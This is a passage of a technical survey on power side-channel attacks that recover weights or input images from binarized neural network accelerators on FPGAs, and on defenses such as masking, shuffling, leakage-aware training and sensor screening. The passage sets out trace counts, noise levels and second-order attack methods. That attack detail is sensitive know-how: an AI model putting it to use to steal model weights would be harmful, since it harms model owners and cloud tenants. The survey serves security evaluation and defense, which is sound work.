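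Errors in one layer also carry over into the attack on the next. In the floating-point networks, rounding removed many small errors. When Qaiss and colleagues changed the last bit of one weight, more than 80% of the partial sums were correct again within a few additions. Integer sums don't round, so a wrong binary weight would affect every later sum for that neuron until the sign function removed the error. This might help the attacker, who could notice the correlations getting weaker and correct the mistake.

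The sign function wouldn't stop every weight error from affecting the activations. Under the same coin-flip assumptions as before, if 1% of the weights in every hidden layer are wrong, about 6% of activations are wrong after one layer, 17% after two and 28% after three. When 17% of the inputs are wrong, the correlation for a single-product prediction falls to about 66% of its original value, so the attacker needs about 2.3 times as many traces. These are estimates rather than results from an attack on a BNN, and trained networks may behave quite differently. The estimates suggest that errors would be manageable in the shallow digit classifiers used in most experiments and more serious in deeper networks.

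An attacker who can't get past a certain layer may still save a lot of work by keeping the layers already recovered and training the rest. Qaiss and colleagues did this with labeled images. The more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. An attacker could presumably do the same with a BNN. DeepEM produced its approximate copies without recovering any weights from the traces, but the copies lost between 1.1% and 26.2% in accuracy.

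### Adding noise

A realistic attack also has to deal with noise. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports recovering a single 32-bit weight with a few hundred traces after profiling. Recovering a whole network is much harder. When Qaiss and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits to their small classifier's traces, the attack needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With 8 bits of noise it needed about 400,000, and with 16 bits 800,000 weren't enough.

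They then estimated a realistic noise level from BarraCUDA, an earlier attack on the electromagnetic emissions of a small GPU. Their simulation matched BarraCUDA's success rate when the noise was about 850 bits. At that level, even with 12.24 million traces, their simulated attack recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights of EfficientNet-B0, a trained image classifier, and 1.7% of those in the second layer.

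Those figures would be too pessimistic for the BNN experiments. A Hamming distance between random 16-bit values has a standard deviation of 2 bits, so 850 bits of noise gives an SNR of about 0.0000055. The 45,000 traces used in the attack on the adder tree imply an SNR of about 0.00033, which is 60 times higher. That SNR corresponds to about 110 bits of noise in the simulation, far more than the 16 bits at which the attack on the small classifier failed. The attack on the adder tree probably succeeded because it only had to choose among 16 distinct guesses, whereas for many floating-point weights, the predicted power is almost the same as for neighboring values.

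Recovering millions of weights may not take many more traces than recovering one group correctly. Suppose an attacker has to choose between two opposite guesses for each weight, and the correct guess always has a correlation of 0.018. With 45,000 traces, the attacker would get about 140 of the 2.9 million weights wrong. With 90,000, they would expect fewer than one error. But this calculation assumes that every weight leaks equally. Weights for rarely changing activations and registers deep in the adder tree would leak less, and the attacker would need enough traces to recover the ones that leak least.

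### Knowing the design in advance

Horváth and colleagues list the hardware design as required knowledge for the attack by Yoshida and colleagues but not for the one by Dubey and colleagues. The second attack seems to require it too, because its leakage model simulates the adder tree cycle by cycle. Li and colleagues defend the assumption that an attacker knows the design, arguing that accelerator designs are often public even when the weights are secret, but Méndez Real and Salvador say implementation details often aren't public.

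A wrong assumption about the network's structure could also spoil an attack on the weights. In Horváth and colleagues' tests on a commercial Xilinx accelerator, 1×4 and 2×2 kernels produced traces that looked almost the same, so an attacker might mistake a 1×4 kernel for a 2×2 one. If the hardware adds one pixel at a time, row by row, both shapes begin with the same two pixels, and the attacker would recover the first two weights correctly. The third pixel is different, so the predictions would stop matching the traces, and the attacker would have reason to try another shape. A circuit that stores only the complete sum wouldn't give this partial match, although for a single-channel binary kernel the attacker could test all 16 weight combinations for each shape.

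Horváth and colleagues could identify handwritten digits without knowing the network's structure because they had labeled traces to learn from. An attacker can't collect labeled traces for unknown weights unless they can load their own weights onto a similar device, as Li and colleagues did.

An attacker can get some of the missing knowledge from traces. Horváth and colleagues report that the attack by Gongye and colleagues started only from known inputs and recovered the accelerator's hardware architecture and the network's layers and kernel sizes. According to Brosch and colleagues, however, the attack could extract weights only from kernels with one input and one output channel.

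## Countermeasures and what they cost

Designers try to make a chip's power consumption useless to an attacker. Masking splits each sensitive value into random parts, called shares, and computes on the shares separately. Hiding leaves the values intact but makes them harder to infer from the power consumption, by balancing the switching or adding noise or random timing.

Dubey and colleagues built MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET, three masked BNN accelerators for FPGAs. BoMaNet closed a leak in MaskedNet, and ModuloNET reduced BoMaNet's overhead.

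### Computing on random shares

Masking works well for sums. For example, pixels of 200, 10, 0 and 255 with weights of +1, +1, -1 and +1 have a weighted sum of 465. To mask this sum, the circuit subtracts a separate random number from each pixel and keeps both the random number and the difference.

| Pixel | Random mask | Pixel minus mask | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57 | 143 | +1 |
| 10 | 130 | -120 | +1 |
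| 0 | 91 | -91 | -1 |
| 255 | 12 | 243 | +1 |

The weighted sum of the masks is 57 + 130 - 91 + 12 = 108, and the weighted sum of the differences is 143 - 120 + 91 + 243 = 357, for a total of 465. The attacker knows the pixels but not the masks, which change on every run, so the attacker can no longer use a guess about the weights to predict what any register contains.

Arithmetic masking splits a value into a random number and the value minus that number. Boolean masking does the same for single bits, using XOR instead of subtraction. To mask a bit b, the circuit draws a random bit m and stores m and b XOR m.

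The circuit must never combine the two shares, because a register holding 465 would leak as it did before. Addition never requires combining them, but a BNN also has to find the sign of each sum and compare the final scores, and both operations depend on the complete value.

### MaskedNet's protected design

The protected version of the MaskedNet digit classifier handles these operations as follows:

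1. The circuit splits each of the 784 pixels into a random 8-bit mask and a difference.
2. The adder tree processes all the masks in one pass and all the differences in a second pass, which gives two totals per neuron.
3. A masked sign function finds the sign of the two totals' sum without adding them in the open. It outputs the activation as two bits whose XOR is the true value.
4. In the next layer, the circuit multiplies by a weight by applying XNOR to only one of these two bits. Lookup tables then add neighboring products in pairs and convert the results back to arithmetic shares for the adder tree.
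5. The output layer compares the ten scores while they are still split.

The sign of a sum depends on the carry into the highest bit, so the sign function uses a chain of 19 lookup tables to compute only the carries, from the lowest bit to the highest, as in addition by hand. Each table takes one bit from each total, the previous carry in masked form, that carry's mask and a new random bit. It outputs the next carry, masked with the new random bit. The chain takes 19 cycles, but registers between the tables let a new neuron enter every cycle.

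For the output layer, Dubey and colleagues rearranged the comparison between two scores, each split into two shares. To test whether a₁ + a₂ is at least b₁ + b₂, the circuit calculates a₁ - b₂ and a₂ - b₁ and finds the sign of their sum. Suppose one score is 30, split into 50 and -20, and another is 24, split into 10 and 14. The differences are 50 - 14 = 36 and -20 - 10 = -30. Their sum is positive, so the first score is higher. Each subtraction combines shares of two different scores, so neither result reveals a complete score. The circuit can reuse the sign function to find the sign of the sum.

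### Why subtraction leaks through the sign

Cryptographic algorithms mostly use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If a pixel and its mask are 8-bit numbers and the subtraction wraps around at 256, every result is equally likely whatever the pixel was, so the result carries no information about it.

Neural networks use ordinary subtraction, so subtracting a mask from a pixel can give a negative result, and this happens less often for bright pixels than for dark ones. If the pixel is above 128, the mask is below 128 half the time, and the difference is then always positive. The rest of the time, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Overall, it is positive 75% of the time, compared with 25% for pixels below 128.

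The problem is worse for extreme pixel values. A black pixel minus a mask is never positive, and a pixel of 255 minus a mask is never negative. A weight of -1 reverses the sign, so an attacker who knows that a pixel is bright can predict the likely sign of the masked product for each possible weight.

Dubey and colleagues kept the masking unchanged and tried to hide the sign bit's power consumption by calculating the bit with wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL). Every WDDL gate has two outputs, the result and its opposite. Both outputs return to 0 before each calculation, and then exactly one rises to 1, so the number of rising outputs is the same whatever the data.

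The two outputs also need wires with equal capacitance, or one will draw slightly more current than the other. FPGA designers have only limited control over this because the vendor's software chooses the wiring. A small electromagnetic probe may also pick up one wire more strongly than the other.

### How MaskedNet held up

The first-order correlation attack needed about 200 traces to succeed with the random numbers off, but with them on it failed at every point that Dubey and colleagues tested, even with 100,000 traces.

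A second-order attack on the activation function succeeded after about 3,700 traces. Such attacks look at how much the power varies instead of its average. Suppose a secret bit is split into two shares, and the power in one cycle is the number of shares equal to 1:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Power | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

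The average measurement is the same for both values of the secret, so an ordinary correlation attack does not reveal it. The variance does differ, so the attacker subtracts the average from each measurement, squares the result and runs the correlation attack on the squares.

Dubey and colleagues present the result as a check that 100,000 traces were enough for the first-order test. It also shows that the masking does little to slow down an attacker who squares the measurements, since the protected accelerator processes 3,700 images in about 1.1 seconds at 24 MHz.

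However, the attack would reveal only a neuron's bias, since the attacker must already know the neuron's weights to predict its activation. The weights are harder to recover this way because the adder tree processes the two shares in separate passes. The attacker would have to combine measurements from two moments in the trace, which Dubey and colleagues didn't try.

Their board also had little noise, and noise affects second-order attacks more than first-order ones. If the noise variance rises tenfold, a first-order attack needs about ten times as many traces, but a second-order attack needs about 100 times as many, because squaring the measurements also squares the noise. By this estimate, 3,700 traces would become 370,000. This is the main reason masking can work well on a noisy device even though a second-order attack exists.

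The sign bit was also imperfectly balanced. Dubey and colleagues sorted 100,000 traces by the bit's true value and compared the average power of the two groups. The groups became distinguishable at 99.99% confidence after about 40,000 traces.

An attacker couldn't sort the traces this way, because the true sign depends on the random mask. They could only guess it from the pixel. If the guess is right 75% of the time, its correlation with the true bit is 0.5, so the attack would need about four times as many traces, or 160,000. The first-order tests stopped at 100,000, so they could easily have missed this leak.

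### BoMaNet: masking every gate

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) removes the need for balanced logic by masking the sign bit like every other bit. It breaks the whole network down into XOR and AND operations and applies Boolean masking to each one. The accelerator is the single-adder design that processes roughly one weight per cycle.

XOR is easy to mask because the circuit can apply it to each share separately. AND is harder. If a is split into a₀ and a₁, and b into b₀ and b₁, then a AND b expands into four products that mix the shares:

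a·b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

XORing the first two products gives a₀·b, which equals the secret b whenever a₀ is 1. BoMaNet therefore uses Trichina's masked AND gate, which starts with a fresh random bit and XORs the products into it one at a time.

This still isn't safe in a real circuit, because signals arrive at slightly different times. If the random bit arrives late, the gate briefly outputs a₀·b anyway. This temporary wrong value, called a glitch, draws power like any other change. Dubey and colleagues added registers inside the gate so that the signals arrive together.

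The registers make the adder slow. Each bit takes five cycles, so a 20-bit addition takes 100, and storing the result takes one more. A neuron with 784 inputs would need 784·101 = 79,184 cycles if the circuit finished each addition before starting the next. Instead, the circuit starts an addition for a different neuron each cycle, rotating through 101 neurons. The hidden layers have 1,010 neurons instead of the usual 1,024 because 1,010 is a multiple of 101.

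Dubey and colleagues tested the accelerator by using a t-test to compare traces for one fixed image with traces for random images. A score beyond ±4.5 indicates a leak with 99.99% confidence. The scores exceeded this limit throughout the run without the random numbers, but when the random numbers were used, the scores for two million traces exceeded it only at the start of the run, where the circuit loads the unmasked pixels.

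Passing the test means that the average power at each instant didn't depend measurably on the image. It doesn't rule out second-order attacks. A second-order test on the full accelerator detected no leakage after one million traces, but the same test on 32 copies of a single masked AND gate detected clear leakage after 500,000. Theory predicts this leakage, which is harder to detect in the full accelerator.

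The tests stopped at two million traces partly because one image takes about 122 milliseconds. The traces took a week to collect and filled 28 terabytes, and calculating one set of t-scores took another three days. Dubey and colleagues estimate that 100 million traces, the number used in some evaluations of AES, would have taken about a year.

### ModuloNET: changing the arithmetic

*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) instead changes the neural network to suit the masking. Its BNN uses modular arithmetic, which removes the sign problem and lets the circuit use low-overhead arithmetic masking for its sums.

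All numbers wrap around at K = 32,768, or 2^15. This only requires a 15-bit accumulator that discards any higher bits. A pixel of 10 with a mask of 300 becomes 10 - 300 = -290, which wraps around to 32,478. With a random 15-bit mask, every result is equally likely.

Values of K/2 or more represent negative numbers, so a neuron outputs +1 if its result is below K/2 and -1 otherwise. In the output layer, a score of -5 becomes 32,763 and would be mistaken for the highest. The circuit therefore picks the highest score below K/2, or the highest overall if none is below K/2.

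K must be large enough for the network's sums. With K = 2^13, only values from -4,096 to 4,095 fit, so a sum of 5,000 would wrap around to -3,192 and the neuron would output the wrong sign. The error rate on MNIST was 35.86% with K = 2^13, 1.5% with 2^14 and 1.23% with 2^15. Larger values of K did not lower it further. The final accuracy was 98.77% on MNIST and 87.83% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.04% and 88.60% for ordinary BNNs.

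ModuloNET masks the sums with one extra adder of 5 to 10 lookup tables, while a 15-bit version of BoMaNet's masked adder takes about 716 lookup tables and 788 flip-flops. ModuloNET still uses Boolean masking for the sign function and the output layer, so it also needs circuits to convert between arithmetic and Boolean shares. Partly because of these circuits, the whole accelerator uses 96 random bits per cycle, compared with 73 for BoMaNet.

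ModuloNET also deals more carefully with glitches. Dubey and colleagues point out that glitches inside the lookup tables of MaskedNet's sign function could reveal the secret. BoMaNet has a similar weak point because it multiplies pixels by weights with masked lookup tables and assumes that each table switches in a single step. ModuloNET uses a newer masked AND gate and comes with proofs that its building blocks stay secure against an attacker who probes one wire at a time, even if that attacker can observe glitches.

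The power measurements used a smaller network, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer instead of 1,024. Dubey and colleagues slowed the clock to 1.5 MHz for precision, and at that speed the full network would have needed about 45 days just to process the two million images. They argue that the smaller network is representative because the hardware repeats the same operations for every neuron. That seems fair for the calculations, although a full-size network also has more memory and control logic.

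The t-scores stayed within the limit for one million fixed and one million random traces, and for ten million traces of a short part of the run. The team also tested the first layer separately, on a version that split all the pixels before the measurement began. This version passed, which supports the earlier explanation that loading the pixels caused the high scores at the start of BoMaNet's run. Dubey and colleagues excluded profiled and second-order attacks. They also cite research in which masked FPGA circuits began to leak at high temperature, voltage or clock frequency, and an attacker who holds the device can often change at least one of these.

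### What masking costs

| Design | Lookup tables | Flip-flops | Cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 20,296 to 55,508 (2.7×) | 18,733 to 33,290 (1.8×) | 3,192 to 7,248 (2.3×) |
| BoMaNet | 1,833 to 9,833 (5.4×) | 1,125 to 7,624 (6.8×) | 2.85 million to 2.94 million (1.03×) |
| ModuloNET | 1,833 to 5,635 (3.1×) | 1,125 to 5,009 (4.5×) | 2.913 million to 2.914 million (1.0003×) |

The abstract of *MaskedNet* gives overheads of 2.8× for latency and 2.3× for area. The paper's table shows roughly the reverse, so the two numbers appear to be swapped.

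BoMaNet's masked accelerator is barely slower than its unmasked version, but the unmasked version was already extremely slow. At 24 MHz, BoMaNet classifies about eight images per second, compared with about 3,300 for MaskedNet. Keeping the added delay small also takes area, since the circuitry that handles 101 neurons at once accounts for about two-thirds of the added logic.

Dubey and colleagues compare the designs by multiplying area (lookup tables plus flip-flops) by the number of cycles. This product is about 80 times as large for BoMaNet as for MaskedNet. The unprotected versions already differ by a factor of 68, because BoMaNet's single adder uses its area less efficiently than MaskedNet's large adder tree. Protection multiplies the product by 5.2 for MaskedNet, which is only partly masked, and by 6.1 for BoMaNet. Masking every gate therefore explains little of the gap, although Dubey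 and colleagues give it as the reason.

The overhead also depends on how much of the accelerator needs masking. For a small convolutional version of ModuloNET, the number of lookup tables less than doubled, from 3,517 to 6,583, because much of the original circuit only calculates memory addresses and doesn't handle secrets.

*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) cites another masked neural network with only 64% more area but an energy overhead of 5.5×. That network uses a threshold implementation, in which no part of the circuit handles all the shares of a secret, so glitches can't combine them. *ARMOR* (2026) masks BNNs in software and concentrates on the activation function and the choice of the highest score, which also complicate the hardware designs.

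### Random order and constant switching

Shuffling is a lower-overhead defense. The circuit adds the products in a new random order on each run, which doesn't change the sum but keeps the attacker from knowing which weight is in use at a given moment. Dubey and colleagues proposed this for BNN hardware but didn't build it.

Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues (2026) combined shuffling with balanced switching in *Make it Darker*. They designed the protection for a custom 40-nanometer chip that calculates XNOR products inside its memory, not for an FPGA accelerator, but they put the logic around the memory on an FPGA to measure that logic's power consumption.

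The memory produces eight products at a time, one from each of its eight banks, and a counter reads them one by one. After 16 rounds, it has counted the 1s among 128 products. In the unprotected version, the counter changes only when a product is 1, and these changes show up in the power trace. A correlation attack on four weights at a time found the correct values after 4,500 traces.

The protected version reads each group of eight in a random order and changes the counter in two ways:

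- It uses a Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which neighboring values differ by exactly one bit. Going from 7 to 8 flips four bits in ordinary binary (0111 to 1000) but only one in a Gray code (0100 to 1100).
- It also moves when the product is 0, alternately up and down, so exactly one bit flips every cycle. If the number of zeros is odd, the circuit subtracts one at the end.

For the products 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, an ordinary counter ends at 3. The protected counter goes through 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. There are five zeros, an odd number, so the circuit subtracts one and also gets 3.

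The attack failed on the protected version even with one million traces. The protection used 33.6% more lookup tables and 36.8% more power, and added no delay. When Mir and colleagues applied BoMaNet's masking to the same circuit, it used 247% more lookup tables and 472% more power. These percentages are for a very small circuit of 193 lookup tables. The new counter reduced accuracy on MNIST by 0.48%, a loss that Mir and colleagues say a decoder for the Gray code would avoid.

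Mir and colleagues' theoretical estimate of the security is much too optimistic. They calculate that the chance of the same order recurring in all 16 rounds is (1/8)^16, and conclude that an attack would need an impossible number of traces. But an attacker interested in one product only needs that product to be in the expected position, which happens in one trace out of eight. The number of traces needed usually grows with the square of this factor, so it rises 8² = 64 times, from 4,500 to 288,000. The quieter counter raises it further, possibly beyond the million traces they collected, but nowhere near the number they suggest.

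An attacker could also avoid the shuffling by targeting the count at the end of each round. By then the counter has processed all eight products, so their order no longer matters, and the attacker has only 256 combinations of the eight binary weights to test. Only the modified counter would protect against this attack, and Mir and colleagues don't report testing it. Their claim that the design resists profiled attacks is also based on an estimate, not an actual attack.

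The same group (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) compared several counter designs in a second paper, *Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators*. They found that duplicating the counter and equalizing both its Hamming weight and Hamming distance worked better than traditional dual-rail logic such as WDDL.

Shuffling could protect inputs as well. Running the kernels in a random order would defeat Wei and colleagues' active attack, though probably not their passive one, which needs only one kernel.

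### Training a network to leak less

Meyers describes a defense meant to protect the network's inputs by changing only its weights. The aim is to find weights that classify images correctly but make power consumption similar for every image.

Training normally adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, but there is no formula for a weight's effect on a voltage sensor. The defender therefore trains a second network to predict the sensor's readings from the weights and the input image. The defender can then train the original network to reduce both classification errors and variation in the predicted power trace.

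This defense needs no extra hardware in the accelerator, so it has the lowest running overhead of the defenses. Its protection depends on how well the second network models the chip, and that network's predictions might not hold for another board or a recompiled circuit. Small differences between images could also remain, and an attacker who can average many runs might still find them.

Meyers and the other researchers tested the training method by repeating the *Power2Picture* attack, which reconstructs the input image from a voltage trace. The attack became less successful, but they had designed the training to resist that attack. The same thesis shows that someone who supplies a network can also use training to choose weights that make its output easier to read from the power trace, without touching the hardware.

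### Recognizing a stolen network

An owner who can't prevent theft may still be able to use the leakage to help detect it. Meyers and colleagues developed a power fingerprint for BNNs on FPGAs. They generate 128 images for a given network, some intended to cause very high power consumption and others very low. A network with different weights shouldn't respond in the same way.

The tests covered ten BNNs on two boards, at temperatures from 0 to 45°C. At least 91% of the images produced high or low power as intended on the right network, compared with at most 70% on the wrong ones. A threshold of 90% therefore identified every network correctly.

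The owner needs voltage sensors on the same chip as the suspected copy and a way to send images to the copy. The ten networks were trained separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fingerprint would still identify the copy if a thief retrained it or recovered some of the weights incorrectly.

### Screening for sensors on a shared FPGA

A cloud provider can inspect each customer's circuit before loading it and reject any that contain a voltage sensor. AWS's ban on combinational loops stops only the simplest ring oscillators. It didn't stop the time-to-digital converter (TDC) that Moini and colleagues ran on F1, because that sensor contains no such loop.

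A stricter check could look for the TDC's long carry chain, but ordinary adders use the same chains. Banning these chains would rule out many legitimate accelerators, including BNNs. Routing delay sensors are even harder to recognize because they rely mainly on the FPGA's wiring.

The provider could instead look for signals that don't settle before a register records them, since a TDC relies on such signals and a normal design avoids them. But whether a signal settles in time depends on the clock speed, so a customer who could raise the clock speed after the inspection might turn a circuit that passed into a sensor.

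Any logic whose delay changes with voltage is a potential sensor, so a list of forbidden structures will always be incomplete. Meyers et al. called this problem "stealthy logic misuse" in the title of a 2023 paper on power analysis in multi-tenant FPGAs.

How well screening works also depends on who does it. A company that buys a circuit block has to inspect it without a cloud provider's help, which may be impossible if the seller supplies the block encrypted. Inspecting circuits also does not protect against an attacker who takes measurements with an oscilloscope.

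### Which secrets each defense protects

| Defense | Protects | Hardest reported test |
|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | Weights and biases | Resisted a first-order attack with 100,000 traces; a second-order attack succeeded with 3,700 |
| BoMaNet | Weights and biases | Passed a first-order t-test with two million traces |
| ModuloNET | Weights and biases | Passed first-order t-tests with two million traces on a smaller network, and ten million for part of a run |
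| Shuffling with a Gray-code counter | Weights | Resisted a correlation attack with one million traces |
| Leakage-aware training | Inputs | Weakened the image-recovery attack it was designed for |
| Pixel substitution | Inputs | Attackers regained some accuracy by retraining |
| Sensor screening | Weights and inputs, against co-tenants only | AWS's check failed to stop a TDC |

Leakage-aware training has the narrowest evidence because the researchers tested it only against the attack it was designed to counter. The evidence for the shuffled counter is the next narrowest, because the correlation attack used to test it relies on a fixed order, which shuffling removes. The t-tests on BoMaNet and ModuloNET provide broader evidence because they can detect any kind of first-order leak, not just one that a particular attack exploits. No one has reported a profiled attack on any of the three masked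 accelerators.

Masking the pixels doesn't protect the image, because the accelerators receive it unmasked and split each pixel only when they need it. An attacker who wants the image can measure the power while the circuit loads the pixels, which is when BoMaNet's t-scores exceeded the limit. Dubey and colleagues explicitly exclude input privacy from BoMaNet's goals, and this exposure doesn't matter if the attacker wants the weights, because that attacker already knows the image. To protect the image as well, the camera or other source would have to split the pixels before sending them.

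None of these defenses is designed to hide the network's structure. Dubey and colleagues treat the number and size of the layers as public, and their masked accelerators follow a fixed schedule that takes the same time for every image. More folding makes it harder to infer an image's category, but folding also leaves a repeating pattern in the trace.
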